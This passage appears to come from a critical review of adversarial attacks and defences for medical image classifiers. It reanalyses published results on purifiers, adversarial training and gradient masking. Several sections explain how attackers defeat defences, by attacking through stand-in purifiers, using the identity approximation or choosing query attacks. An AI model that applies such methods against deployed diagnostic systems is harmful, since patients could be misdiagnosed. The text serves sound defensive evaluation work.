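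A budget of 0.4 can turn a mid-grey pixel almost black or almost white, so it is strange that this did no more harm than a budget of 0.001. A possible explanation is an error in the evaluation, because the recall and accuracy for clean images conflict. If every image has one label, average recall weighted by class size equals accuracy. The paper's figures for the two match on attacked images, but on clean images recall is 0.33 to 0.38, about what guessing among three classes would give, while the stated accuracy is 83% to 86%. Predictions and labels in different orders would produce this pattern, as would several other mistakes. The headline figure of 67 points is also wrong, since a fall from 86% to 33% is 53 points. Until somebody resolves the conflict between recall and accuracy, these results can't show that the attacks worked or that the autoencoder repaired anything.

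MedRDF, which takes a vote over noisy and filtered copies of a scan, has stronger results. In their review of earlier defences, Ashraf and colleagues list its best accuracy under attack as 91.4%. That is the highest figure across many combinations of network, data set and attack, so a typical result is presumably lower. The attacks included PGD, Carlini–Wagner, and SPSA and RayS, which need only a system's outputs. The figure is stronger evidence for the defence if Xu, Zhang and Zhang, who developed MedRDF, ran SPSA and RayS against the full system, including the vote, and not just the bare classifier, because those attacks would then have adjusted to the defence without any gradient.

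The same review covers Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation, which groups nearby brightness values into intervals before the classifier trains on the images. On COVID-19 X-rays attacked with PGD, it raised accuracy by up to 45 percentage points, compared with up to 44.5 for ordinary rounding of the brightness values. Under FGSM, the gains were 37 and 36.5 points. Since ordinary rounding did almost as well, the protection probably comes from rounding away small changes, and an attacker who knows the interval boundaries can push pixels across them.

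### A denoising study that measured image quality

*Adversarial Defense for Medical Images* covers four kinds of image: skin lesions, pathology, chest X-rays and OCT (optical coherence tomography) scans of the retina. Its attack changes as few pixels as possible, and it measures success by how closely the denoised image resembles the original. The autoencoder performed consistently on all four data sets by this measure, but the resemblance does not show how many diagnoses it corrected.

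Image quality and diagnostic accuracy don't always improve together. A common measure of image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixels between 0 and 1 is −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared error. Suppose an attacker turns one black pixel white in a 224×224 image. The mean squared error is 1/50,176, so the PSNR is 47 decibels, which is very high. A denoiser that removes the white pixel but introduces typical errors of 0.01 everywhere else gets 40 decibels. By this measure the attacked image is better than the repaired one, even if the classifier diagnoses only the repaired one correctly. With a denser attack, a denoiser can also raise the PSNR without restoring the correct diagnosis, as the pixel-trained denoiser in the COVID-19 study did.

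### Purifiers on tissue and skin

Ankile and colleagues tested diffusion purification on PatchCamelyon, a set of small patches cut from lymph-node slides, half of which contain cancer. They attacked a 101-layer ResNet with PGD at a budget of 2/255, which cut its accuracy on 1,000 test patches from 87% to 6%. Purification raised accuracy back to 75% and kept clean accuracy close to 87%. With a sample of this size, the 75% has a margin of error of about three points.

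Their comparison with plain noise shows why the guessing rate matters. Noise without the reverse diffusion process raised accuracy under attack from 6% to 58%, most of the way to the 75% reached with purification, but guessing would give 50%. Measured from the guessing rate, noise alone recovered 8 points and purification recovered 25, out of the 37 that the undefended classifier had on clean patches. The learned reverse process therefore accounted for most of purification's gain over guessing.

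Ankile and colleagues say they used adaptive attacks "designed with full knowledge of the model's defense", but the formula they give maximises the classifier's loss on x + δ and contains no purifier. Including the purifier would require calculating through 40 random denoising steps, and they don't describe doing this. The 75% is therefore best read as a result against attacks that ignore the defence.

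They also chose the noise level, t, by accuracy on attacked validation patches. Accuracy was similar over a wide range of levels and fell once t exceeded 0.20, so the result probably did not depend on the exact level. A stronger or different attack could still shift the best range. Training used about 30,000 tissue images and took a couple of hours on one graphics processor, so a pathology department could repeat it cheaply. A better-trained diffusion model might well do better.

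Wang, Li and Shen attacked only the undefended classifier when they tested their multiscale method for skin images, and they made the test easier still by tuning the method to each attack budget. Their results therefore apply to a clinic that knows how strong the attack will be and faces an attacker who does not know about the defence.

There is less medical evidence for GAN purifiers than for diffusion purifiers. Ashraf and colleagues' review lists a 2021 comparison on X-rays that included InvGAN, a GAN-based defence, an autoencoder, and several networks with pruning or attention layers. The highest success rate was 77.2% against PGD and 69.5% against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. The study was about pruning and attention, and these figures are for its best method, so they don't show how well InvGAN did.

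### CLIPure and counterattack on medical image–text models

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) added two training-free defences, CLIPure and test-time counterattack, to CLIP. Counterattack is based on the observation that an attacked image's features are unusually stable under random noise, so it makes its own small change to the incoming image to move the features away from where the attacker put them.

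The images came from MedMNIST, a standard collection, and showed organs in CT slices (11 classes), colon tissue (nine) and kidney cells (eight). Five simulated hospitals trained the final layer jointly without sharing images, and the CLIP encoder stayed fixed. The table gives accuracy under FedAvg, in which the hospitals average their parameters. The two figures in each attacked column are for PGD with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05.

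| Images | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with counterattack | Attacked, with CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ CT | 90.1% | 77.0% / 49.1% | 21.0% / 16.2% | 73.8% / 53.2% |
| Colon tissue | 84.7% | 37.8% / 12.4% | 31.3% / 22.7% | 39.0% / 19.2% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 3.7% / 0.0% | 32.1% / 32.1% | 3.7% / 0.0% |

Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences mitigate the attacks and that CLIPure is the more consistent, but their results support a much weaker claim. In these rows, CLIPure changed accuracy by between −3 and +7 points. Under the weaker attack, Counterattack reduced the organ classifier's accuracy from 77.0% without a defence to 21.0%.

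Counterattack's one apparent success, on kidney cells, is probably an artefact. Accuracy was 32.07% for all four attacks at all three strengths, and also in a separate experiment in which the team had planted a backdoor in the kidney model. This would happen if the classifier gave every image the same label and that label was correct for 32.07% of them.

The attack success rates don't support the conclusion either. On kidney cells under PGD, they are 64.9%, 70.2% and 72.8% for the three budgets without a defence, and within 0.1 percentage points of those values with either defence. A defence that raised accuracy from 0% to 32% should also have changed the success rate, so the published rates probably don't account for the defence.

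The test was also easier than its budgets suggest. The strongest iterative attacks took ten steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.03 from its starting value, although the budget was 0.05. At the middle setting, ten steps of 0.001 can use only a third of the 0.03 budget. The images ran from −1 to 1, so if the budgets applied after that rescaling, they are half as large on a 0–1 scale. However, one-step FGSM uses its whole budget, and changes of 0.05 counted as visible under the similarity measure that Fime and colleagues used.

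CLIPure's most impressive result came under FedPer, a scheme in which each hospital keeps its own final layer. On colon tissue, accuracy under strong PGD was 0.0% without the defence and 48.5% with it. Under the weak attack, however, accuracy with CLIPure was only 24.6%. An attacker with the larger budget could also use the weak perturbation, so the system's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 24.6%, not 48.5%. Fime and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without the defences and describe no attack designed to get through them. They also give no accuracy for clean images with either defence on, which would have shown whether counterattack was damaging ordinary organ scans.

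### Adversarial training tested on the attack used in training

A white-box attack generated against an adversarially trained network automatically takes the defence into account. A researcher can still ignore the defence by accident if they generate adversarial images from the original network, retrain it on some of them and test it on the rest, without attacking the retrained network itself.

Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, appear to have tested their defences with attacks that ignored them. They started with 1,000 retinal photographs showing mild, moderate or severe diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and expanded the set to 6,497 images with flips and rotations. They then made perturbed copies with FGSM, DeepFool and speckle noise, and fine-tuned the DarkNet-53 network on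 the result. A second defence combined the network's features with hand-designed measures of texture. They report 99% accuracy and conclude that the model is robust.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the 99% result, which is evidence only that a network can learn to ignore three particular kinds of perturbation. Speckle noise is much easier to resist than PGD because it is random and isn't designed to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. A network trained on FGSM can also still be vulnerable to PGD. If Lal and colleagues enlarged the data set with flips and rotations before dividing it into training and test sets, copies of the same retina could be in both, and the network could score well by recognising individual eyes.

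A network trained on FGSM images may learn to read the diagnosis from the perturbation itself. The attack raises the loss for the true label, so the sign pattern of the perturbation depends on that label, and the network can learn to associate one pattern with disease and another with health. Researchers call this label leakage. A network that does this is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. AuntMinnie's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* describes the same problem with attacked medical images generated by a GAN. The researchers it covers found that routine adversarial training on these images inflated the scores, so they developed a training scheme that does not depend on the labels.

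Results for PGD also vary widely. According to Ashraf and colleagues' review, Khriji and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained five networks on X-rays, including a MobileNet and a ResNet-50, and reached at best 84% accuracy under FGSM and 82% under PGD. In a 2022 study of cancer images by Joel and colleagues, PGD lowered accuracy on mammograms by up to 53 points, and adversarial training raised it by only 3.7 points. Part of this gap must come from differences in images, budgets and networks. But because results range from a gain of about four points to a nearly complete recovery, readers can infer little about how well a medical classifier is protected just from knowing that it was adversarially trained.

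### Comparisons of several defences on the same images

Dong and colleagues point out that there is still no unified, fair way to measure medical defences. They built a benchmark in response, but it covers only adversarial training methods. *A Comprehensive Review and Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Adversarial Attack* also covers preprocessing and feature enhancement, and its open issues include how to evaluate whether defences transfer and adapt. Comparing defences on the same images would remove one source of confusion, provided that each is tested against an equally capable attacker.

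Ankile and colleagues ran such a comparison on their lymph-node patches, with adversarial training as a baseline. The table shows their results beside those for the COVID-19 X-rays. PGD had a budget of 2/255 in all the lymph-node rows. The X-ray rows cover FGSM and PGD at random budgets up to 8, presumably out of 255.

| Defence and classifier | Images | Guessing | Clean, no defence | Clean, defence on | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defence on |
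|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser, VGG-19 | COVID-19 X-rays | 33% | 91% | not reported | 8% | 82% |
| Same denoiser, CovidNet | COVID-19 X-rays | 33% | 87% | not reported | 64–67% | 33% |
| Noise only, ResNet-101 | Lymph-node patches | 50% | 87% | 66% | 6% | 58% |
| Diffusion, ResNet-101 | Lymph-node patches | 50% | 87% | close to 87% | 6% | 75% |
| Adversarial training, GoogLeNet | Lymph-node patches | 50% | not reported | 70% | not reported | 57% |

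Diffusion beats adversarial training here by 18 points under attack and by about 17 on clean patches. Ankile and colleagues searched widely for good adversarial training settings and tried seven network designs, but six ended up guessing and only GoogLeNet, an older design, learned the task. They suggest that the task itself causes the difficulty, because a few cancerous pixels decide the label and a network trained to ignore small changes may have to ignore those pixels too.

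The comparison is still unfair in two ways. First, the networks differ. The purifier works with a ResNet-101 that others had already trained well on this data set, while the baseline is a GoogLeNet, and without a score for an ordinarily trained GoogLeNet we can't tell how much adversarial training reduced its accuracy. Second, the attacks differ. PGD against GoogLeNet presumably used the parameters of the adversarially trained network, whereas PGD against the other system ignored the purifier. Even so, GoogLeNet lost 13 points and the purified system lost about 12. GoogLeNet would probably have lost fewer if it had faced perturbations made for some other network, as the purifier in effect did. The figures are good evidence that diffusion preserves clean accuracy better on this task, but they don't establish that it is more robust.

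Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, report an even larger advantage over adversarial training. They used X-rays from a collection of 14,410 images taken in routine practice at a hospital in Aachen. Their system averages the outputs of a small convolutional network and a random forest of 200 decision trees, which uses statistics such as the skewness of the brightness values. Under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.006 (1.5/255), the system had an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for adversarial training.

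These AUCs measure how well the system detects attacks, not how well it diagnoses disease. The two classes in the test are "clean" and "adversarial", so 0.919 is the chance that the system gives an attacked X-ray a higher score than a clean one. The rise in AUC from 0.863 at a budget of 0.003 to 0.919 at 0.006 confirms this, because a larger perturbation makes an attack easier to detect but diagnosis harder. The false positives are clean images that the system took for attacked ones, not healthy patients wrongly labelled as ill. Chahid and colleagues nevertheless present the system's 108 false positives, compared with 138 for the convolutional network alone, as a clinical advantage.

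Adversarial training was bound to do badly in this comparison, because it is meant to make a network respond to an attacked image exactly as it would to the clean one. A network that did this perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.5 at telling the two apart. Chahid and colleagues describe the baseline as their convolutional network retrained on PGD examples. The same network without that retraining had an AUC of 0.901, so the random forest added only 0.018, and most of the gap comes from comparing a detector with a network that is not meant to detect attacks. They state that the attacker can use the network's gradients but not the rest of the system. The study is a modest result about detection and does not show whether adversarial training, denoising or purification gives more correct diagnoses.

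### If attackers had only transfer attacks

If a hospital keeps its classifier's parameters secret, attackers have to compute perturbations on a substitute, which makes them weaker than the attacker in most of the tests above. Attacks made for VGG-19 reduced its accuracy to 8%, but CovidNet kept 64% to 67% accuracy under them. A defence would therefore have less lost accuracy to restore, and the scores against perturbations made for the real classifier could well underestimate how it would perform against these weaker attackers.

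Keeping the defence secret is not enough if outsiders can submit images and see the classifier's outputs, because they can then run a query attack such as Square. Every query passes through any filter in place, so the attack adapts to the filter even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. A company that sells a classifier as an online service can't easily prevent this. A hospital that runs one on its own network has a better chance, although an insider could still submit images.

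An attacker who has only a substitute model can still take the defence into account. JPEG compression and median filters are obvious guesses, and the attacker can put one in front of the substitute, attack the two together and send the resulting image to the hospital. The defence-unaware scores apply only if the attacker guesses wrong, and the published documentation of a certified medical device may describe much of the defence.

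The guided denoiser can fail even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence. A hospital would want to know how a denoiser trained for its own classifier handles perturbations made for a different one. Kansal and colleagues did not test this combination. They tested a matched denoiser on perturbations made for the same classifier (82%) and a mismatched denoiser on transferred perturbations (33%). A matched denoiser may do well on transferred perturbations, but the results rule out placing one "universal" guided denoiser in front of several classifiers, at least without testing each pair.

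Diffusion purification is the better candidate on present evidence. It is not tied to one classifier or one attack, and it kept nearly all of the clean accuracy on lymph-node patches, though that result comes from a single small study that tested one attack at one perturbation budget. Adversarial training does not rely on keeping the defence secret, but a hospital that faces only transfer attacks would have to accept its drawbacks for protection it doesn't need.

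Whether a defence improves overall accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a classifier has 87% accuracy on clean images and 65% under transfer attacks, much like CovidNet, and a purifier changes these figures to 85% and 75%, roughly as on the lymph-node patches. If q is the share of images that have been attacked, overall accuracy is 87 − 22q without the purifier and 85 − 10q with it, so the purifier helps only if q is above 17%. If attacks cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 6%, as in the white-box test, the threshold is about 3%. A network like the adversarially trained GoogLeNet, with 70% accuracy on clean images and 57% under attack, would do worse than the undefended classifier against the transfer attack, even if every image were attacked.

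Average accuracy doesn't fully measure a defence's value, because a fraudster attacks the images on which money depends. An insurer that uses a classifier to approve expensive operations might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy on honest claims to stop a few costly false ones. For ordinary diagnosis, where nobody has yet documented an attack, keeping the classifier's parameters and outputs private is a better first step than adding a filter that alters every patient's scan.

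A hospital that wants a filter can test it against the threat it expects. Its engineers would train several substitute networks of different designs on public images, attack each one with and without common filters in front, and send the resulting images through the complete system. They should also send clean scans through it, and report the scores for each diagnosis separately. These scores would reveal that a system with an overall accuracy of 33% had stopped finding any disease, whereas the overall figure alone might suggest a weak defence that needs more tuning.

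## Tests in which the attacker targets the defended system

Any white-box attack on an adversarially trained classifier already targets the defended system. If the defence is a filter or a purifier, the tester also has to compute gradients through that component, which may mask them. If it does, the measured robust accuracy is high even though a better attack would defeat the system.

### How gradient masking creates false robustness

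Randomness and memory limits can also mask gradients, as rounding does. A random purifier gives a different gradient on every run. A diffusion model passes the image through its network a hundred times or more, and graphics processors often lack the memory to trace the gradient through all those passes, so testers have to approximate it.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the patient's score is 1, a disease probability of 73%, and an attacker with a budget of 1/255 can lower the score by 1.97. Suppose a random purifier leaves the score unchanged on average but adds noise to each pixel's gradient that is typically five times as large as the true gradient. An attacker who relies on a single run then moves many pixels the wrong way, so the test underestimates how far the score can fall. Averaging the gradient over more runs reduces the noise.

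| Runs averaged | Pixels moved the right way | Fall in score | Disease probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.31 | 67% |
| 20 | 81% | 1.24 | 44% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.88 | 29% |

The purifier and classifier are the same in all three rows, but a tester would report an unchanged diagnosis with one run and a changed diagnosis with 20.

Evaluators handle randomness in a defense by averaging gradients over several runs. They handle rounding with the identity approximation, which computes the gradient as if the filter did nothing. For a long diffusion process, they compute the gradient through a shorter stand-in that fits in memory, then send the resulting image through the real system. They can check the gradient by also running an attack that doesn't need one, such as Square. If Square finds more errors than PGD, the gradient was probably misleading.

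Thorough tests take a lot of computing time. When Dong and colleagues timed attacks on an ordinary 18-layer network for retinal photographs, PGD took 23 seconds and AutoAttack took 739. A purifier multiplies both times, because every query and gradient step has to pass through it. This probably helps explain why so many medical studies attacked only the bare classifier.

### Defense-GAN and other early purifiers

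Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the identity approximation for filters in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Their attacks completely defeated six of these seven, including the input transformations of Guo and colleagues, and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN.

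Athalye and colleagues' attack misled Defense-GAN on 45% of handwritten digits, leaving accuracy at 55%. Samangouei and colleagues had reported 93.3% against an FGSM transfer attack, but the two attacks used different norms and budgets, so the difference between the figures does not measure how much the claim was inflated. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial digits that the generator itself can produce, which undermines the theory behind the defence more than the lower accuracy does. A perfect search would return such a digit unchanged and pass it to the classifier, so part of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy came from its imperfect search.

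Other early purifiers did worse. Nguyen and colleagues list results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for an attack that combines the identity approximation with averaging, at a budget of 8/255. PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more likely pixel values, had 95% clean accuracy and 9% robust accuracy. ME-Net, which deletes pixels and reconstructs them, had 94% clean accuracy and 15% robust accuracy.

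### How DiffPure's scores fell

DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under the same attack, with the same data and budget, which seemed to end this pattern. However, the identity approximation assumes that a purifier barely changes the image, and DiffPure changes images far more than a filter does. Nie and colleagues had therefore tested it with gradients computed through the diffusion process, and reported 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack.

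DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recalculating the intermediate images instead of storing them. The recalculated images are inexact, so the gradients are too. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that this can overstate robust accuracy. Their attack used a surrogate process, which runs the reverse diffusion in fewer, longer steps so that the whole gradient fits in memory. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 63.1% under AutoAttack and to 46.8% under PGD with averaging, with the same defence and perturbation budget.

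Guided purifiers pull the image towards the input at each step. Nguyen and colleagues report that one of them, GDMP, also had poor robustness in Lee and Kim's more careful, full-gradient tests. They attribute this to purified images ending up so close to the attacked input that they regain its perturbation. This is a serious setback for medical use, because conditioning on the input looked like the most promising way to keep a lesion from disappearing.

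In the same year, Kang and colleagues proposed DiffAttack, which also aims to disrupt the intermediate images of the diffusion process, not only the final diagnosis. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used it with a stand-in purifier on everyday photographs, at a budget of 4/255. It misled the DiffPure-protected system on 60.0% of the images.

### Purifiers in 2026

NADD, the high-noise purifier of Nguyen and colleagues, corrects each intermediate image by pulling it towards a point at a chosen distance from the input. The distance must be small enough to preserve the content but large enough to keep the perturbation from returning. The correction also has to stop before the end of the reverse process, because robust accuracy fell almost to zero when Nguyen and colleagues applied it throughout.

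NADD needs fewer than 38 reverse steps, so a tester can compute its full gradient. That makes its results more credible than DiffPure's original ones. The table compares NADD with earlier defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same classifier design. The last row shows the strongest adversarially trained network of that design in the comparison, which needs no averaging because its output is not random.

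| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD, averaged for random defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 63.1% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier (eight runs per image) | 90.2% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 63.4% | 66.0% |

NADD has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and adversarial training has the highest under PGD. Robust accuracy measured under one attack is only an upper limit on a defence's true robustness, so the fair comparison uses each defence's lower score, which puts adversarial training ahead of NADD by 63.4% to 59.5%. The averaged PGD attack reduced accuracy by at least 11 points more than AutoAttack did for all three purifiers, probably because AutoAttack's standard components suit systems that give the same answer every time.

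On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 76.2% clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record among both purification and adversarial training methods. Lee and Kim's purifier scored 42.15%, and the best adversarially trained network in the comparison scored 39.1%. But NADD was tested on only 512 images, so its margin of error is about four points, twice its lead over Lee and Kim. If averaged PGD is also the stronger attack on ImageNet, NADD's true robust accuracy is lower.

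Newer adversarially trained networks also seem stronger than the ones NADD beat. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 4/255, PGD misled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 on 32.2% of photographs, but a 2025 network, ConvNeXt-B, on only 14.2%. They chose photographs that every network classified correctly, so these figures do not convert directly into ImageNet accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues did not test attacks designed around NADD's noise and correction, leaving them to future work.

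### Why filters are easier to attack through than diffusion

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, each in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, on everyday photographs attacked at 4/255. The paper reports the share of images each system got wrong under three kinds of attack. In the last column, the attacker optimises the image through a small public diffusion purifier and then sends it to a system with a different purifier.

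| Purifier | Attack ignores it | Identity approximation | Stand-in diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Maps of how each purifier alters a clean image explain the results in the middle column. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression return something close to the input, as the identity approximation assumes. Diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to an unattacked image, so a gradient that ignores these changes points in the wrong direction.

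In the last column, this advantage disappears once the attacker uses a better approximation. DiffPure failed on 6.0% of images when the attacker ignored it and on more than ten times as many when the attacker used a different diffusion model as a stand-in. By contrast, an attack computed through a mean filter misled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. An attacker who does not know which purifier a hospital uses would therefore do best to assume that it uses diffusion.

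Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers share weaknesses because they all leave the same regions of an image sensitive, and that a private purifier gives little protection once a similar one is public. Their test supports this only for an attacker who already has the classifier, because every purifier, including the attacker's stand-in, was paired with the same ResNet-50. A hospital that also kept its classifier's parameters secret would face a weaker attack.

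Attacks transferred far less often between adversarially trained classifiers. A PGD attack on one misled another on an average of 5.8% of images at the same perturbation budget.

### No comparable test of a medical purifier

All these purifier results come from everyday photographs. None of the medical studies of generative purification discussed so far describes an attack through the purifier, so there is no medical figure to compare with NADD's 44.23%. Among the denoisers, MedRDF may be an exception, if its developers ran their query attacks against the complete voting system.

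The best medical purification result, Ankile and colleagues' 75% accuracy on attacked lymph-node patches, is comparable to the figures in the "attack ignores it" column because the attack did not take the purifier into account. On photographs, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 94% under that kind of attack to 36% when the attack used a stand-in for the purifier. Purification might hold up better on tissue slides, because they vary less than photographs and a diffusion model may learn them more completely, but no measurements show that it does.

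### Adversarial training on retinal photographs

In medical imaging, adversarial training is the main defence that has been tested against defence-aware attackers. Dong and colleagues' benchmark includes Messidor, a set of 1,200 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. They trained on 960 of these, leaving 240 for testing. The table shows the accuracy of a two-class, 18-layer ResNet on clean images and under AutoAttack. MPAdvT is a training method designed for diagnostic networks, and HAT is a general-purpose one.

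| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.3% | 12.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 58.8% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 46.3% | 25.4% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 54.6% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 58.7% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 53.8% | 46.3% | 20.0% |
| Same answer for every image | at least 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% |

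At 8/255, every trained network was less accurate than a program that ignores the image and always names the larger class (last row). Such a program is right at least half the time, and no attack can change its answer. MART lost less than six points at this attack strength, while the standard network lost all its accuracy. The last row suggests that MART's loss may be small because its answers depend little on the image.

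If the two classes are healthy and diseased, always answering "diseased" would be right for 54.5% of Messidor, which has 546 photographs without retinopathy and 654 with it. MART's clean accuracy of 55.0% is 132 correct answers out of 240, and under AutoAttack at 2/255 it still got 131 right. A network that had learned almost nothing except to give the more common answer would produce such figures. The fall to 49.2% at 8/255 shows that the image still had some influence on MART's answers.

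The other methods fit the same explanation. Among the trained networks, HAT and TRADES have the highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy at 8/255, while MART has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest at 8/255. Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage of PGD training and MART to the way these methods generate their training attacks. This may be part of the reason, but a network can also resist an attack by being less sensitive to the image. Accuracy alone can't separate these two explanations, but recall for each class would.

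PGD training looks better at 1/255 and 2/255, where it kept 57.5% and 55.2% accuracy, compared with 12.8% and 3.8% for the standard network. But its clean accuracy is only four points above the 54.5% line, less than the margin of error of about six points for 240 images. The standard network's clean accuracy was clearly above that line, so on this task the training removed most of what made the classifier useful.

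When the networks classified all four retinopathy grades, perturbations of 8/255 reduced the standard network's accuracy from 50.0% to 0%, the PGD-trained network's from 46.7% to 28.3%, and the MART-trained network's from 42.5% to 36.7%. Always answering "no retinopathy" would be right for 45.5% of Messidor, so none of the trained networks clearly beat that baseline even on clean photographs.

Wide-ResNet-28-10, a larger network with more and wider layers, did better. After HAT training, it graded 61.2% of clean photographs correctly, well above the 45.5% line, and 43.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so it kept more than two thirds of its correct answers. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that a retinal classifier can be both informative and robust, and it agrees with the experiments on handwritten digits in which small networks gave every image the same answer.

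### Signs of masking in the benchmark

Under the Square attack, which does not use gradients, the two-class networks at 8/255 scored 43.8% with PGD training and 50.0% with MART, slightly higher than under AutoAttack. The gradient-based attacks therefore seem to have found most of the errors, and a stronger attack would probably give similar scores.

On the four-grade task, the 18-layer network trained with HAT had 11.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but 6.3% under Square and 1.7% under AutoAttack. Square does not use gradients, so it should not beat PGD unless the gradient is partly misleading. Reporting only the PGD result would have overstated HAT's robustness almost sevenfold. The poor result was specific to the 18-layer network, since HAT had the highest score of all methods on both Wide-ResNet and the much smaller MobileNetV2.

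A weak attack can make even an undefended network look more robust than it is. Under FGSM, the standard four-grade network's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 20.4% when the perturbation budget increased from 4/255 to 8/255, but PGD reduced it to zero at 8/255. FGSM's single large step had gone past many of the inputs that the network would have misclassified.

Dong and colleagues also tested transfer attacks computed on a MobileNetV2. At 8/255, PGD images reduced the standard two-class network to 10.4% accuracy, while the PGD-trained network fell only from 58.8% to 55.8%. Even at 1/255, transferred PGD images cut the standard network's accuracy from 71.3% to 47.5%. These results suggest that a hospital may still need adversarial training even if it keeps its model's parameters secret.

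### Skin images and chest X-rays

On skin images with two classes, the trained networks had clean accuracies of 61% to 69%. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, accuracy was 53% for TRADES and 55% to 58% for the others. At 8/255, it fell to between 19% and 36%. Always predicting the more common class would again have scored at least 50%.

AUC is a better measure here because a classifier that gives every image the same score has an AUC of 0.5, whatever the class sizes. Dong and colleagues used it on 10,000 X-rays sampled from ChestX-ray14, a public collection labelled for 14 chest diseases. They trained networks at budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 and attacked them with PGD.

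| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.626 | 0.531 | 0.355 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.304 |

The trained networks' clean AUCs are as high as the standard network's, so they haven't started giving every image the same score. Under attack at 1/255 and 2/255, they still rank diseased images above healthy ones more often than not, while the standard network does not. At 4/255 they do little better than guessing. At 8/255 the AUC is 0.355, so the attacker can usually make the network score a healthy X-ray higher for disease than a diseased one, even though the network was trained at this budget. AutoAttack might lower these AUCs further.

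The benchmark also covers medical image–text models. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on chest X-rays from one hospital collection, MIMIC, and attacked it with PGD on three unseen collections, presumably at the usual maximum of 8/255. FARE did slightly better than TeCoA on all three, both with and without an attack, which supports the earlier case for it. With FARE, the attack lowered the AUC from 0.866 to 0.694 on CheXpert and from 0.702 to 0.541 on ChestX-ray14. On PadChest, a Spanish collection with 192 diseases, some of them rare, the AUC fell from 0.627 to 0.505, which is almost the same as random ranking. The PadChest result conflicts with the survey's conclusion that robustness "generalizes effectively" to new data.

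### Kidney and stomach cancer slides

A study of pathology slides reported far more favourable results. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and two types of stomach cancer, using slides from 897 kidney patients and 191 stomach patients. For each cancer, they tested the networks on 249 patients from another hospital.

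They compared a ResNet, a convolutional network that builds up from local detail, with a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The table gives AUCs under PGD at budgets of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, all less than half a brightness step on a 0–1 pixel scale. The adversarially trained ResNet was trained on PGD images at the largest budget.

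| Cancer and network | Clean | 0.06/255 | 0.19/255 | 0.38/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
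| Stomach, transformer, adversarially trained | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

For kidney cancer, adversarial training restored almost all of the ResNet's performance under attack. Performance was measured by AUC, so a network that gives the same answer for every slide couldn't have produced this result. Dual batch normalisation also protected the network, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

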